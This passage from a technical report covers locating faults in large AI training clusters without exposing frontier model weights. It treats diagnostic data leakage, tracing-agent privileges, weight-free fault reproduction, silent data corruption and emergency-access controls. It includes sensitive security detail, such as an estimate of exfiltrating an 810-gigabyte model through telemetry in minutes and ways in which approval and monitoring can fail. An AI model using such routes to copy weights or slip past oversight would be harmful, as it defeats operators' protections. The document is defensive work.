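- If every rank joined but some are not hung, the tool infers that those ranks ran a different operation from the others, and it names them.
- If every rank joined and all are hung, the tool infers a hardware fault and names the rank with the fewest sends and receives.

The third check can work when every stack trace looks the same, because a rank with a broken network card may stop sending before its neighbours do. The comparison has to allow for how data travel. All counts should match when ranks pass data around a ring, but only ranks at the same level are comparable when data pass up and down a tree.

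The tool also separates slow calculation from slow communication. It compares how long each rank spent in a collective with *T*<sub>base</sub>, the normal duration:

*P* = (*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>) / (*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*<sub>base</sub>)

Here *T*<sub>max</sub> and *T*<sub>min</sub> are the longest and shortest times that any rank spent in the collective. Suppose the normal time is 10 milliseconds, but most ranks spent 60 and one spent 12. Then *P* = 48/50 = 0.96. A value near 1 means that one rank arrived late and passed through quickly, while the others spent a long time waiting for it. The tool identifies the rank with the shortest time as the cause. A value near 0 means that every rank spent a long time in the collective, which points to slow communication, so the tool looks for the rank with the lowest rate of sends or receives. Meta's tool applies the same idea to slow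 jobs and flags the ranks with the lowest total time in collectives as suspects.

Ant Group's engineers tested their tool on 16 GPUs by freezing processes, mismatching operations, breaking network cards and slowing down GPUs. The tool located all six kinds of fault they had defined, while none of the five other methods they tried covered more than three. But the engineers had derived the six kinds from their own clusters and designed the tool's measurements around them, so this result is unsurprising.

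The production results are more useful. The earlier comparison, 47 hours by hand and 6 minutes with the tool, was for hangs, and 5 of those 6 minutes were spent waiting for the alarm. For slowdowns, average diagnosis time fell from 74 hours over four cases to 2 minutes over ten. The jobs ranged from 16 to 4,000 GPUs, but most were near the bottom of that range. Of the 36 cases in the two months, 16 involved 128 GPUs or fewer and only 3 involved more than 2,048. Some of those three may have come from the month before the tool arrived. *CCL-D* therefore gives good evidence that the method works on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, but at most a few encouraging cases on jobs with thousands.

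### What injected faults leave untested

With 1,500 trials, the sampling error in Meta's 97.8% is less than one percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is whether the injected failures resemble real ones. Engineers know which server they broke, which makes scoring easy, but they can only inject faults they have thought of. Salpekar and colleagues do not report results by fault type, so readers cannot reweight them to match the mix of failures in production.

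The test was also based on the assumption that a server was at fault. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at Alibaba Cloud in which every server was healthy. A training job on about 1,500 GPUs failed, and engineers could reproduce the fault on the full set of machines but not on any subset. The cause was a network switch that silently dropped packets larger than one kilobyte, so a tool that always blames a server would probably have picked a healthy one. Alibaba's regular network checks had missed the fault because they used 64-byte packets, and the tests on subsets had missed it because engineers had arranged them to keep traffic away from the upper levels of the network.

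Real faults can also be intermittent or affect two machines at once. An injected failure that reliably hangs a job is probably easier to locate than one that appears every few days. Meta's test jobs were also far smaller than its largest runs, where records from some ranks are more likely to be late or missing. The test did not cover slowdowns or numerical faults. A silent error can corrupt a job's weights without delaying any collective, so these tools could report the job as healthy.

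Production records avoid some of these problems. *EROICA* (2026) describes a system that profiles every machine in clusters totalling about 100,000 GPUs, and reports that it diagnosed difficult performance problems with 97.5% success over a year and a half. But in production, nobody can score the tool's answer until somebody has established the true cause, so problems that nobody solved may be missing from the total.

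### Diagnosing a customer's job from outside

Much like the operator of a locked-down cluster, a cloud provider must find the faulty machine, but customers do not want the provider to read their code, let alone their models. Alibaba built its system, Aegis, under this restriction.

The first version of Aegis relied on logs and error codes. If a machine reported a critical error, such as a missing GPU, Aegis isolated it and restarted the job. If connection errors appeared on only two machines, Aegis isolated both. Alibaba set the limit at two because isolating more would waste too many healthy machines. This is much stricter than ByteDance's limit of eight, perhaps because a cloud provider could rent those machines out. If errors appeared on many machines, Aegis checked whether they all involved connections to or from one GPU. If none of these checks found the cause, Alibaba had to take all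 of the job's machines offline for testing. Dong and colleagues found that 71% of the failures that had spread across machines were unrelated to the network, although the first error message usually indicated a network problem.

The second version replaced the communication library, which training software loads as a separate component, so customers did not have to change their code. For each GPU and type of collective, the new library counts the collectives launched, the transfers requested and the transfers finished. If one GPU has launched fewer collectives than the others, the fault occurred during its calculation. If a GPU has requested more transfers than have finished, the fault is somewhere in communication, and Aegis tests the connections involved.

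With these counts, Aegis could diagnose nearly 100% of failures without taking machines offline, up from 77%. Idle time due to diagnosis fell by 71% with the first version and by a further 91% with the second, or about 97% in total. These figures come from Alibaba's own language-model project, not from customers' jobs. The project grew more than fortyfold over the 16 months, and its engineers must have learned a good deal, so Aegis may not account for all of the improvement.

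Aegis finds the machine to remove but often not the underlying cause, which engineers look for later. Alibaba must also maintain a modified communication library for every version its customers use. Although the provider never opens a shell in the customer's container, its code runs there. The library handles all the data that ranks exchange, including gradients and, in some training methods, the weights themselves, so the customer has to trust that it only keeps counts.

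Other arrangements require more work from the customer. Crusoe, a cloud provider, asks customers in its support page *How To Enable NCCL Debug Logging for Collective Timeout Failures* to attach the flight recorder's file and the communication logs to their request for help. In the page's example, a job on eight servers fails after several hours with the recorder off, so the customer has to turn it on and rerun the job until it fails again. On a frontier run, that second failure could cost far more than the recorder, which is a good reason to leave it on. *FLARE* (2026) describes a tracing program that ran continuously across 6,000 GPUs for more than eight months, so always-on collection is practical at that scale.

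### What diagnostic data can reveal

The safety of these methods depends on what the exported data contain. The table below ranks common outputs from least to most revealing. The ranking is a judgement that assumes a careless or malicious export, since most of these outputs can be harmless when engineers configure them well.

| Output | What it contains | What an outsider could learn | Weights? |
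|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counters | Temperatures, error codes, traffic volumes | How large and how busy the job is | No |
| Communication records | Type, order and size of each collective | How the operator divides the model, and some layer sizes | No |
| Stack traces without local variables | Names of functions and line numbers | The structure of the training code, including hints of unpublished methods | No |
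| Memory-allocation snapshots | Size and origin of each block of GPU memory, but not its contents | Much of the model's architecture | No |
| Logs | Whatever programmers chose to print | Training results, samples of data, passwords printed by mistake | Not normally, but possible |
| Stack traces with local variables | The values that each function was working with | Settings, access keys, training text | Possibly fragments |
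| Core dumps | A copy of one process's memory | Nearly everything the process held | Yes, that rank's share, unless excluded |
| Checkpoints | Weights and training state | The whole model | Yes, all of them |

The methods from ByteDance, Meta, Ant Group and Alibaba can locate most hangs with the first three kinds of output plus some logs. So, at least for hangs, keeping the most dangerous outputs inside a locked-down cluster makes debugging only slightly harder.

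Logs rank higher than their everyday use suggests because they are free text, and a programmer who prints a variable while debugging can put almost anything into them. Apple's rule that only logs specified in advance may leave a machine is a reasonable answer, although it makes unexpected faults harder to investigate. Flight-recorder files belong slightly lower in the table than bare communication records because they include call stacks.

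According to cyber.wtf's *Python Object Introspection* (2026), a common tracing tool called py-spy can read a stack trace from a core dump as well as from a live process. The trace is safer to export than the dump, so an approved program could extract it on the locked-down node, export only the trace and delete the dump.

### Does a tracing agent just move the privilege?

ByteDance built its tracer partly on py-spy, which reads a training process's memory directly and reconstructs the stack trace from Python's internal data, so the process does not have to produce the trace itself. On Linux, attaching to a process that is already running usually requires administrator rights. Inside a container, it requires the SYS_PTRACE permission, which Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, does not grant by default. cyber.wtf reports that the tool can inspect Python processes in any container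 when it is run from the underlying server.

This is very close to the debugger permission that a locked-down node takes away from people. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page, that permission lets a process change another's memory as well as read it. Where server memory holds checkpoints, a tracing agent with this permission on every machine could, in principle, read the entire model. The agent also always has access, while an engineer would have to request it.

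The usual reply is that a program can be restricted in ways that a person cannot. An engineer at a command prompt chooses each command after seeing the result of the last, so no reviewer can check the session in advance. A diagnostic agent runs the same code every time, so reviewers can read that code before anyone signs it. They can also fix its output format so that only function names and line numbers leave the machine. Someone who broke into the central analyser would then get stack traces but not the model's weights.

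This reply is sound for a small program that does one thing, but it fails in several common situations, including when the caller can choose the output. One option makes py-spy print local variables, so an agent that accepts arbitrary options from a central controller has no fixed output format. The operator should remove that option from the program, because a policy against using it will not stop an intruder.

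Extensible tools have a similar problem. *Distributed Debug Server* describes a PyTorch tool that runs a small web service on every rank and collects stack traces, flight-recorder data and performance profiles from all of them through one page. Its developers have tried simple requests on 100,000 ranks and designed it so that anyone can easily add tools. This is convenient on an ordinary research cluster, but on a locked-down node each added tool is new code running beside the weights with a new kind of output, so the original review no longer covers everything the service can do.

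A review also doesn't help much if an attacker takes over the agent. The operating system grants permission to the process, whatever code it is running, so an attacker who exploits a bug can use that permission and ignore the output format. Granting the permission only while a job is hung would reduce this risk. Reviewers also have to check every update to the agent, as they do with training code.

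Even a fixed format can carry stolen data if it is large enough. Suppose that attackers controlled the software on all 16,384 GPUs of a job like Llama 3's and could fill one megabyte of telemetry per GPU every 20 seconds. They could send out about 16 gigabytes each round, and the whole 810-gigabyte model in about 17 minutes. This is an extreme case, since Meta's tool typically uses less than a megabyte and someone might notice that the records made no sense. Still, operators should limit the volume of diagnostic data as well as its format.

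An operator can also avoid granting the tracing permission. The flight recorder runs inside the training process, which already has access to the weights. Wang proposes that each rank publish its current training step and operation, along with a short description of each collective it is about to join. If a rank freezes, its last published position is already outside the process, and a monitor can detect that it has fallen behind. No other program has to read the rank's memory, so the operator can keep the strictest ban on debuggers. Engineers may, however, learn which rank stopped without learning what its main thread was doing. This hardly matters for a hardware fault, because they can evict the machine, but they may need the full stack trace to diagnose a bug in the training code.

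When an operator does need stack traces, the analyser can run inside the same protected area as the training machines, so the raw traces never have to leave. For most hangs, only a server name and a probable cause must come out, and these fit in about a hundred bytes.

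## Reproducing faults on machines without frontier weights: controlled tests

For most hangs, engineers only need to know which machine to replace. To debug programming errors and numerical faults, they usually have to rerun the failing code, changing one thing at a time and inspecting intermediate values, which they cannot do on a locked-down node without a login. They can instead reproduce the fault on a weight-free host, a machine that never holds frontier weights, and use debuggers and core dumps freely there. An intruder on that host could still steal the training code, but not the model.

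### What a reproduction has to keep

Besides its weights, a training job has properties such as the shapes of its tensors (the arrays of numbers that GPUs work on), the order of its operations, and the pattern of communication between its ranks, all of which depend on the software versions. A reproduction has to keep whatever triggers the fault and can replace the rest.

| Fault | What has to match | What engineers can usually replace |
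|---|---|---|
| Out-of-memory error | Tensor shapes, number formats, software versions | Weights, wording of the training text, most layers, most machines |
| Slow operation | Tensor shapes, order of operations, type of GPU | Weights, training text |
| Hang caused by code | Order and size of the collectives, lengths of the texts | Weights, wording of the text |
| Error in a layer's mathematics | Layer types, parallel settings, realistic values | The secret weights, most layers |
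| Silent data corruption (SDC) | The faulty machine, and perhaps its load, temperature and exact values | Hard to know in advance |

These are rules of thumb, and engineers often don't know which row applies until they have reproduced the fault. This makes a failed attempt hard to interpret, because they may have left out the trigger or the fault may be rare.

### Replaying a job with random numbers

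*Mystique* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that records one step of a PyTorch job and turns it into a stand-alone program. The recording, called an execution trace, lists every operator (a basic operation such as a matrix multiplication), the order in which the operators ran, and the shapes and number formats of their tensors, but not the tensors' contents. The program fills the input tensors with random numbers and runs the operators in the original order.

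This is good enough for measuring speed because most operators take the same time whatever their input values. Embedding lookups are an exception because their input values determine which parts of memory the GPU reads. For these, Mystique uses typical values from Meta's production jobs.

On one GPU, Mystique's replayed steps differed from the original time by 2.5% to 9.8% across four models, not counting the operators it could not replay. In a speech-recognition model, those operators took about a quarter of the time, and the replay was 28% shorter than the complete original step. On 64 GPUs, a replayed recommendation model took 113.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 102.5 for the original, and each GPU drew about 10% less power. The lower power hardly matters for a benchmark, but it means the replay could fail to reproduce a hardware fault that appears only under heavy load.

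Meta built Mystique to make benchmarks, but its engineers have also located network problems by replaying only the communication steps in a trace. Because the trace never contains frontier weights, the method works without them but cannot reproduce a numerical fault that depends on the original values.

A newer system can restore some of those values. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*, describe RankLens, which runs the original training program for one rank on a single GPU. The program behaves as though all the other ranks existed. Whenever it tries to communicate with them, RankLens intercepts the call and supplies a substitute. Engineers choose how realistic the substitute is:

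- With structure only, they can check that the rank makes the right calls in the right order.
- With timing added, each call also takes as long as it did in the real job, or as long as past records suggest it would, so engineers can study delays.
- With values added, RankLens inserts the recorded contents of selected messages, and engineers can follow a bad number through the code with an ordinary debugger.

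In tests that imitated jobs of 8 to 64 GPUs, the communication pattern for training tensors matched exactly and the timing error stayed below 5%. Neither result measures how often RankLens would reproduce a real fault, and frontier jobs are hundreds of times larger.

Recordings of only the structure and timing of messages should work with random weights. Recording the values too is riskier, because the messages can include slices of the weights, which are part of a checkpoint. An operator should keep recordings that contain values on locked-down machines.

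Some traces contain such values by design. *Fake Runs, Real Fixes* (Zarkadas, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google tool that pauses an accelerator with a debugger and records each instruction along with the memory contents it reads. One recording covers a couple of layers, so it would normally include some of their weights. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares training systems using traces that contain operators, communication events and timestamps rather than memory contents. A rule that allows traces to leave a locked-down cluster therefore has to specify what they may contain.

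### Comparing machines bit for bit

A defective GPU needs a different kind of test, because engineers have to run a computation on that particular GPU and know the correct result. They can use a harmless model for this, provided that every healthy machine produces exactly the same result.

Healthy machines often get slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order may change from one run to the next. Engineers must keep the order the same in every run before they can treat a one-bit difference as evidence of broken hardware.

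ByteDance runs such a test when a job produces NaN values and the standard GPU and network checks find nothing. Each machine builds a reference model of the same general type as the real one, loads predefined weights and takes one training step on a fixed input. One configuration uses two-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, so it runs on eight GPUs. The system then compares all the machines' outputs and removes any machine with a wrong result.

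The reference model contains no frontier weights, but ByteDance runs the test on production machines that may still hold checkpoints. The same program would work equally well on a machine the operator had cleared.

ByteDance needs its own tests because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, Extended Utility Diagnostics, misses many faults. Wan and colleagues report that it catches only 70% of machines with SDC faults. The true figure could be lower, since ByteDance can only count the faulty machines it eventually identified. The tool also once removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, and training slowed down afterwards.

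A single step may be too short to expose an intermittent fault, so Meta's test runs for many steps on one server. Salpekar and colleagues explain that engineers supply the same data in the same order, switch off an optimised attention routine, and turn off automatic algorithm selection. Every healthy server should produce an identical checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, so engineers look for servers whose checkpoints differ.

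This test must use a much smaller model than the one Meta is training, because a model with two trillion weights takes up about 4,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and eight H100 GPUs hold 640. Because the test model is small, its checkpoints would be of little value to a thief. But the test uses repeatable routines instead of the faster ones the real job uses, so it could miss a defect that only the faster routines trigger.

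### ByteDance's two-phase replay

When simpler measures fail, ByteDance's system tries a replay, a reduced rerun with fewer layers and fewer copies of the model but the same tensor and pipeline parallelism. Wan and colleagues argue that ordinary stress tests change the pattern of calculation and communication too much to reproduce some faults.

The system divides the machines into groups twice, in two different ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 corrupts its calculations:

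1. The system puts neighbouring machines together in six groups of four. Machine *x* goes into group ⌊*x*/4⌋, which means *x* divided by 4 and rounded down. Each group runs the reduced job. Group 3, which contains machines 12, 13, 14 and 15, fails.
2. The system regroups the machines by the remainder when *x* is divided by 6. This again gives six groups of four. Group 1, which contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, fails.
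3. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups, since ⌊13/4⌋ = 3 and 13 mod 6 = 1.

The answer is unique as long as the group size is no larger than the number of groups. Four consecutive numbers always have different remainders when divided by 6, so no two machines can share a group in both phases. All groups run at the same time, so the system needs only two rounds regardless of cluster size. Repeatedly halving a cluster of 1,200 machines would take up to 11 rounds.

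The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is normal for SDC. If two are faulty, it produces a short list of suspects. For example, if machines 4 and 13 were both faulty, the failed groups would overlap at machines 4, 7 and 13, and the operator would have to evict machine 7 as well, even though it is healthy.

The fault must also reappear in both phases. If it shows up in only half of replays, the system has a one-in-four chance of detecting it in both. The method can also miss a bad connection between two machines. Machines 13 and 14, for example, are together in the first phase but apart in the second, so the second phase might find nothing wrong. The method would probably also have missed Alibaba's switch fault, described earlier, because that fault appeared only when the full set of machines ran together.

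Two-phase replay runs on the suspect machines while they are still in the production cluster and may hold checkpoints, so it does not avoid frontier weights. The reduced job could start from random weights, but the published procedure does not specify what the job loads. Engineers do not have to log in, though, because the system regroups the machines and compares the results automatically.

### Reproducing software faults with Plumbline

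Engineers don't need the suspect machine to investigate software faults. Amazon's Plumbline system provides the best recent evidence that they can find most causes at small scale. Wen and colleagues used it in September and October 2026 to test 13 combinations of three training frameworks and five openly released models. It found 61 problems, including 32 silent ones, where training continued without reporting an error. The investigation traced 50 of the 61 to the responsible code.

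In one case, a model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight nodes during its first backward pass. Every rank in the last pipeline stage had requested hundreds of gigabytes in a single block. Such a large request suggested an operation whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. Plumbline ran the model's first layers on one node with long texts, and the same error appeared in about three minutes. The cause was a step in the attention calculation that requested:

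memory in bytes = 2 × (*b* × *L*) × (*b* × *n*) × 512

Here *b* is the number of texts the GPU processes together, *L* is their length in tokens (word fragments), and *n* is the number of stored entries each text can attend to. Doubling *b* quadruples the memory. After rounding, the formula exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs. The formula depends only on sizes, so random weights would have reproduced the error just as well.

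Other checks depend more on realistic weights. Plumbline's step check trains the first layers of a released model for one step and compares the gradients with those from a trusted, slower implementation:

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖*g*<sub>ref</sub>‖

Here, *g* is the gradient from the framework under test, *g*<sub>ref</sub> is the trusted gradient, and the double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. A component fails if *s* is more than four times the normal variation between correct runs. *s* was at most 3.44 times that variation where no defect was known, and at least 4.35 times where a known defect caused a failure. The limit separates these groups only narrowly, and a subtler error could pass.

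The step check uses the released models' real weights. For a company training a secret model, the important question is what random weights would miss. Some of Plumbline's findings suggest that they would miss less than one might expect:

- One framework multiplied certain gradients by eight. This error would show up with almost any weights.
- One optimizer stored weights in a format too coarse for small updates, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. A typical update was about 0.000005, which rounds away for any weight larger than about 0.002. Random weights with a common starting spread of 0.02 are mostly larger than that, so they would have revealed the problem too.
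- One framework loaded some square matrices with their rows and columns swapped. The model's loss (its prediction error) started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. With random weights the loss would be high either way, so engineers would have to compare the loaded numbers with the original file.

Random weights are probably least realistic where the weights' values decide which code runs. All five models have many small subnetworks, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. A trained model may send far more tokens to some experts than to others, while a model with random weights may spread them more evenly and never trigger a fault that depends on an expert being overloaded.

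A laboratory can mostly solve this without its frontier weights. It can test with an openly released model or, if its architecture is new, briefly train a small throwaway model with the same types of layer. A thief who stole the throwaway model would learn the architecture but wouldn't gain the frontier model's abilities.

Small tests are better at explaining problems than at discovering them. Complete training runs first revealed 21 of the 61 problems, including all nine that depended on text length. Plumbline's largest recommended configurations use only 16 nodes of eight GPUs, so it provides little evidence about faults that appear only on thousands of GPUs. The 61 problems came from software, and Plumbline is not designed to find defective chips.

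A coding agent does most of the work under a person's supervision. The agent cannot change the rules for passing a check and needs the person's approval for critical changes, such as a rerun outside the plan or a fix that alters what a check measures. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records before the person confirms it.

These approvals are meant to make the findings reliable, not to protect weights. Wen and colleagues intend to move towards full automation, which would give people fewer chances to notice an agent doing something unexpected. That is a good reason to run such agents on machines without frontier weights, where a mistaken or hijacked agent would have none to copy.

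### Faults that may not reappear

SDC is much harder to reproduce than a software fault. The best evidence comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, who obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for it. They paired each one with a healthy machine, trained identical models on both, and compared the results. Several machines behaved in ways that would defeat a short test:

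- Three of the 15 showed no errors when the experimenters compared results after every attention and feed-forward block.
- One trained correctly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift away from the healthy machine's.
- One rarely made errors when the experimenters checked each block, but made them at every step when they checked only once per step. Frequent checks keep the chip less busy, which seems to make the fault rarer.
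- One produced a model that gave exactly the same answers as the healthy machine's on two sets of questions but different answers on about 5% of a third.

So watching a faulty machine closely may stop the fault from happening. The sample is also biased towards easy cases, because all 15 machines had already failed a test and the study could not include any whose faults the provider's tests had missed.

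Ma and colleagues also found that the loss doesn't always show the damage. During pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on healthy ones even as the weights drifted apart. In the worst case, SDC changed the gradient by 5.1% of its size. The effects were sometimes worse during fine-tuning. On one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly.

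In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for the hidden damage. They deliberately flipped bits in two small models, changing 100,000 values at a time in 1% of training steps. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to. These errors caused only modest jumps in the loss, while errors in most other places caused larger jumps that faded as training continued. Both models had under 140 million weights, so the pattern may differ in a frontier model, but the result supports comparing the numbers inside a model instead of relying on its loss.

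Xia and colleagues studied only transient errors, which leave no defect in the chip. Testing the machine afterwards cannot reproduce these errors, so the live job has to catch them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. This requires no login or diagnosis, although a machine with a permanent defect may repeat the error.

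Meta's case of the 32 corrupted weights, described earlier, shows another limit of testing without frontier weights. All 32 were in one expert of one layer. Engineers traced the fault to a server from that position, which they could learn only from the frontier model. A test on a separate machine might have confirmed that the server was faulty, but they could not have used it to find which server to test.

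Engineers might be able to find this kind of damage without a login. An approved program on the locked-down nodes could scan the weights for sudden jumps and report only the layer, position and server. A jump as large as the one at Meta would be easy to spot, but most of the errors that Ma and colleagues measured were far smaller and would not stand out.

Given these difficulties, Wang's SCOUT design instead keeps the test inside the live job, with its real weights, memory use and temperature. It gives the same piece of work to several ranks that hold the same part of the model, reduces each result to a short signature, and treats any rank whose signature differs from the majority's as faulty. Llama 3's layout, for example, provided 128 equivalent ranks for each part of the model.

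Repeating work in the live job takes some GPU time, so SCOUT samples layers and covers the model gradually. Although this method uses frontier weights, it is attractive for security because the weights stay on machines that already hold them, and only short signatures and a verdict need to come out. For SDC, it is probably a better first choice than weight-free reproduction. Weight-free tests remain useful for software faults and for checking machines that the operator has already removed.

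### Clearing a machine before testing it

A suspect machine taken straight from the frontier run may still hold weights in memory and on its drives. The operator has to clear both before the machine joins a weight-free pool, or an ordinary test login would also give access to any weights left there.

Clearing takes more than deleting files. A reasonable order would be:

1. Drain the machine. The scheduler stops giving it work, and the training job replaces it with a spare.
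2. Save the error counters and hardware logs that contain no weights, because a restart may erase them.
3. Revoke the machine's credentials and move it to a separate network. A machine that kept its old access could download the weights again from another server.
4. Cut the power long enough to empty the GPU and ordinary memory, and erase the drives, including any swap space and old core dumps.
5. Install a fresh system and confirm from another machine that the drives no longer hold readable data.

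Broken hardware can interfere with the fourth step. Nobody can overwrite a drive that has become read-only, as some of Meta's did. If the operator encrypted the drive from the start and kept the key elsewhere, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. Otherwise, a technician should remove the drive before anyone uses the machine for tests.

Restarting the machine can also make the fault disappear, at least for a while. A GPU that has cooled down and just restarted may pass tests it would have failed an hour earlier. The operator can reduce this problem by running the automated tests first, while the machine is still locked down, and clearing the machine only if engineers need to investigate by hand.

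The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues borrowed were due to return to production after repair, which is sensible given what they cost. But anyone using a machine in the test pool has unrestricted access to it and could leave altered software or firmware on it. Before the machine rejoins the locked-down cluster, the operator should reinstall everything from signed copies and check the firmware. If the machine then causes another numerical fault, the operator should send it for repair even if it passes every test.

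## How emergency access works: approval, expiring credentials and session recording

Engineers can't reproduce every fault on another machine, so an operator may keep an emergency way to log in to a locked-down node. Google describes in unusual detail how it runs such access in *How Google protects its production services* (2024) and the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). Both describe production servers in general, not training clusters.

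### One request from start to finish

The example below is invented, but it combines controls that Google and others describe.

A training job hangs at 02:00. Automatic tools identify one server as the cause, remove it and restart the job, which hangs again at the same step. Rolling back the latest code does not help. Stack traces show that one rank is waiting for a reply from the storage system, but not why. No approved diagnostic tool reports the network connections and system messages on that rank's machine, so at 02:40 the on-call engineer decides to look at them directly.

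1. **Reason.** The engineer files a request that names the incident, the machine, the role needed and a period of one hour.
2. **Authentication.** The engineer confirms their identity with a hardware security key.
3. **Approval.** A second on-call engineer reads the request and agrees to it.
4. **Credential.** A server called a certificate authority issues a certificate that works for one hour, on that machine, in that role.
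5. **Session.** The engineer connects through a gateway, which records the session and limits how much data can leave.
6. **Expiry.** After an hour the certificate stops working and the gateway closes the connection.
7. **Review.** The next day, somebody who was not involved compares the recording with the stated reason.
8. **Rebuild.** The operator removes the machine from the job, wipes it and reinstalls its software before it can receive weights again.

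A ticket number is a better justification than free text because a program can check it. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend such structured justifications in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book. In the example, the system could check that the incident is open and that the machine belongs to the affected job. For its more sensitive services, Google requires the justification to refer to an ongoing emergency.

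The hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. The login service sends a random number, and the device signs it when the engineer touches a button. The signature also covers the website's address, so a fake login page cannot reuse it. The key gives much less protection if an attacker already controls the engineer's laptop, because malicious software can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open connection.

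The role determines what the engineer can do after logging in. A network-diagnosis role could let an engineer list connections and read system messages but not attach a debugger or read GPU memory. At Google, engineers are "eligible" for a powerful role but hold it only after a request is approved, typically for less than a day. For a machine that holds weights, an hour seems a better default, since an engineer who needs longer can ask again.

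### The matching NIST controls

The US standards agency NIST defines most of these steps in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue known as SP 800-53. Four of its controls apply most directly:

| Control | What it requires | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two authorised people must approve the commands or actions that the organisation lists | Approval |
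| AC-2(2), temporary and emergency accounts | The system automatically removes or disables these accounts after a set period | Expiry |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | The organisation approves and monitors remote maintenance, uses strong authentication, keeps records, and closes the connection when the work ends | Authentication, approval, session, expiry |
| AU-14, session audit | The organisation can record or view the content of a user's session in circumstances it defines | Session, review |

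The catalogue leaves the important details to each organisation. The wording of AC-3(2), which the security company Tenable reproduces in *NIST 800-53*, has a blank where the organisation lists its privileged commands. An operator that lists only "delete a checkpoint" meets the wording while still letting one person log in without a second person's approval.

NIST also does not treat a second approval as essential in a crisis. According to an older edition of its guidance, reproduced by the open-source security project SIMP in *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, activating an emergency account may bypass the normal authorisation process because organisations need these accounts quickly. An operator that wants two people to approve every emergency login therefore has to make that rule itself.

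### What an approver can judge

A well-designed request form lets the second engineer check in a couple of minutes that the job has stopped, that the requester is on call, that the diagnostics point to this machine, and that the requested role and period are no broader than the work needs.

The approver can't know what the requester will type after logging in, or whether somebody else controls the requester's laptop. They also can't easily tell whether the requester caused the fault to get access. This is a realistic worry for a training job, because an engineer who can change the training code can probably make the job hang.

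Social pressure weakens approval further. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may be uncomfortable refusing a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent team audit a share of all approvals. The pressure is probably worse at 02:00, when thousands of GPUs are idle and the approver wants to go back to sleep. An operator could measure the problem by occasionally sending approvers test requests that they should refuse.

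Someone must also be awake to approve requests, so the operator needs a second on-call rota for approvers, preferably in a time zone where it is daytime. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The safest rule is that the system calls the next approver after a few minutes and never approves a request by itself. If each approver independently misses 5% of calls, three approvers called in turn would all miss about one request in 8,000.

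Google lets one person open a shell alone only when the approval system itself has failed. Staff generate the keys for this through a separate, auditable process and store them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google logs a complete transcript whenever anyone uses them. Barrett and colleagues add that only the team responsible for keeping the system running should have this access, and that the team should test it regularly. On networks where access doesn't normally depend on a user's location, they would allow emergency access only from particular rooms with extra physical security.

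### Approving a person or approving each command

Once an approver agrees to a login, the engineer can run any command the role permits. The alternative is to approve each command before it runs.

Google does this with restricted administrative tools that it calls safe proxies. An engineer sends a command to the proxy, which decides whether to run it on the target machine. A case study by Google in the same book describes one version, the Tool Proxy:

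1. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns its output and exit code.

Except in break-glass situations, the target machine accepts administrative commands only from the proxy, so engineers cannot bypass the proxy. Harmless commands, such as checking memory use, can run without approval.

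The approver then knows much more about what they are agreeing to, but may still not know what the command will do. If the command runs a Python script, for example, the approver learns little without reading the script. Google's example policy allows one administrative program to run with any parameters once an approver agrees, so the approver still has to understand those parameters.

Approving each command also takes longer. If an engineer needs 30 commands and each approval takes one minute, the approvals add half an hour to the outage. The approver can shorten the delay by joining the session and watching live, and the operator can allow read-only commands in advance. In the storage example, the engineer could then list connections and read system messages without approval, but would still need it to restart a service.

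The proxy also brings problems. It can fail, so Google runs several copies. Its rules can contain mistakes, so Google provides templates, and the example policy includes a test. An attacker could try to take over the proxy, since every command passes through it. Google limits the damage by running each command with the caller's permissions, so the proxy has little power itself.

An even narrower option is a tool that does one job. Google prefers such tools when engineers know in advance what they need, because they have few functions and return structured data. A training cluster could have one tool that lists a machine's storage connections and another that returns recent driver errors. Barrett and colleagues describe a simple way to build one by restricting an SSH key to a single command.

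These tools also prevent accidents. Safe proxies are one part of Google's programme to remove people's direct access to production. Google estimates that the programme could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages the company evaluated.

In a few cases, Google still lets teams that work on low-level infrastructure use a shell, with a second person's approval, for complex faults that safe proxies cannot practically handle. Some training hangs may well be faults of this kind. On a training cluster, it makes sense to try a narrow tool first, then individually approved commands, then an approved shell.

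### Two people or one compromised system

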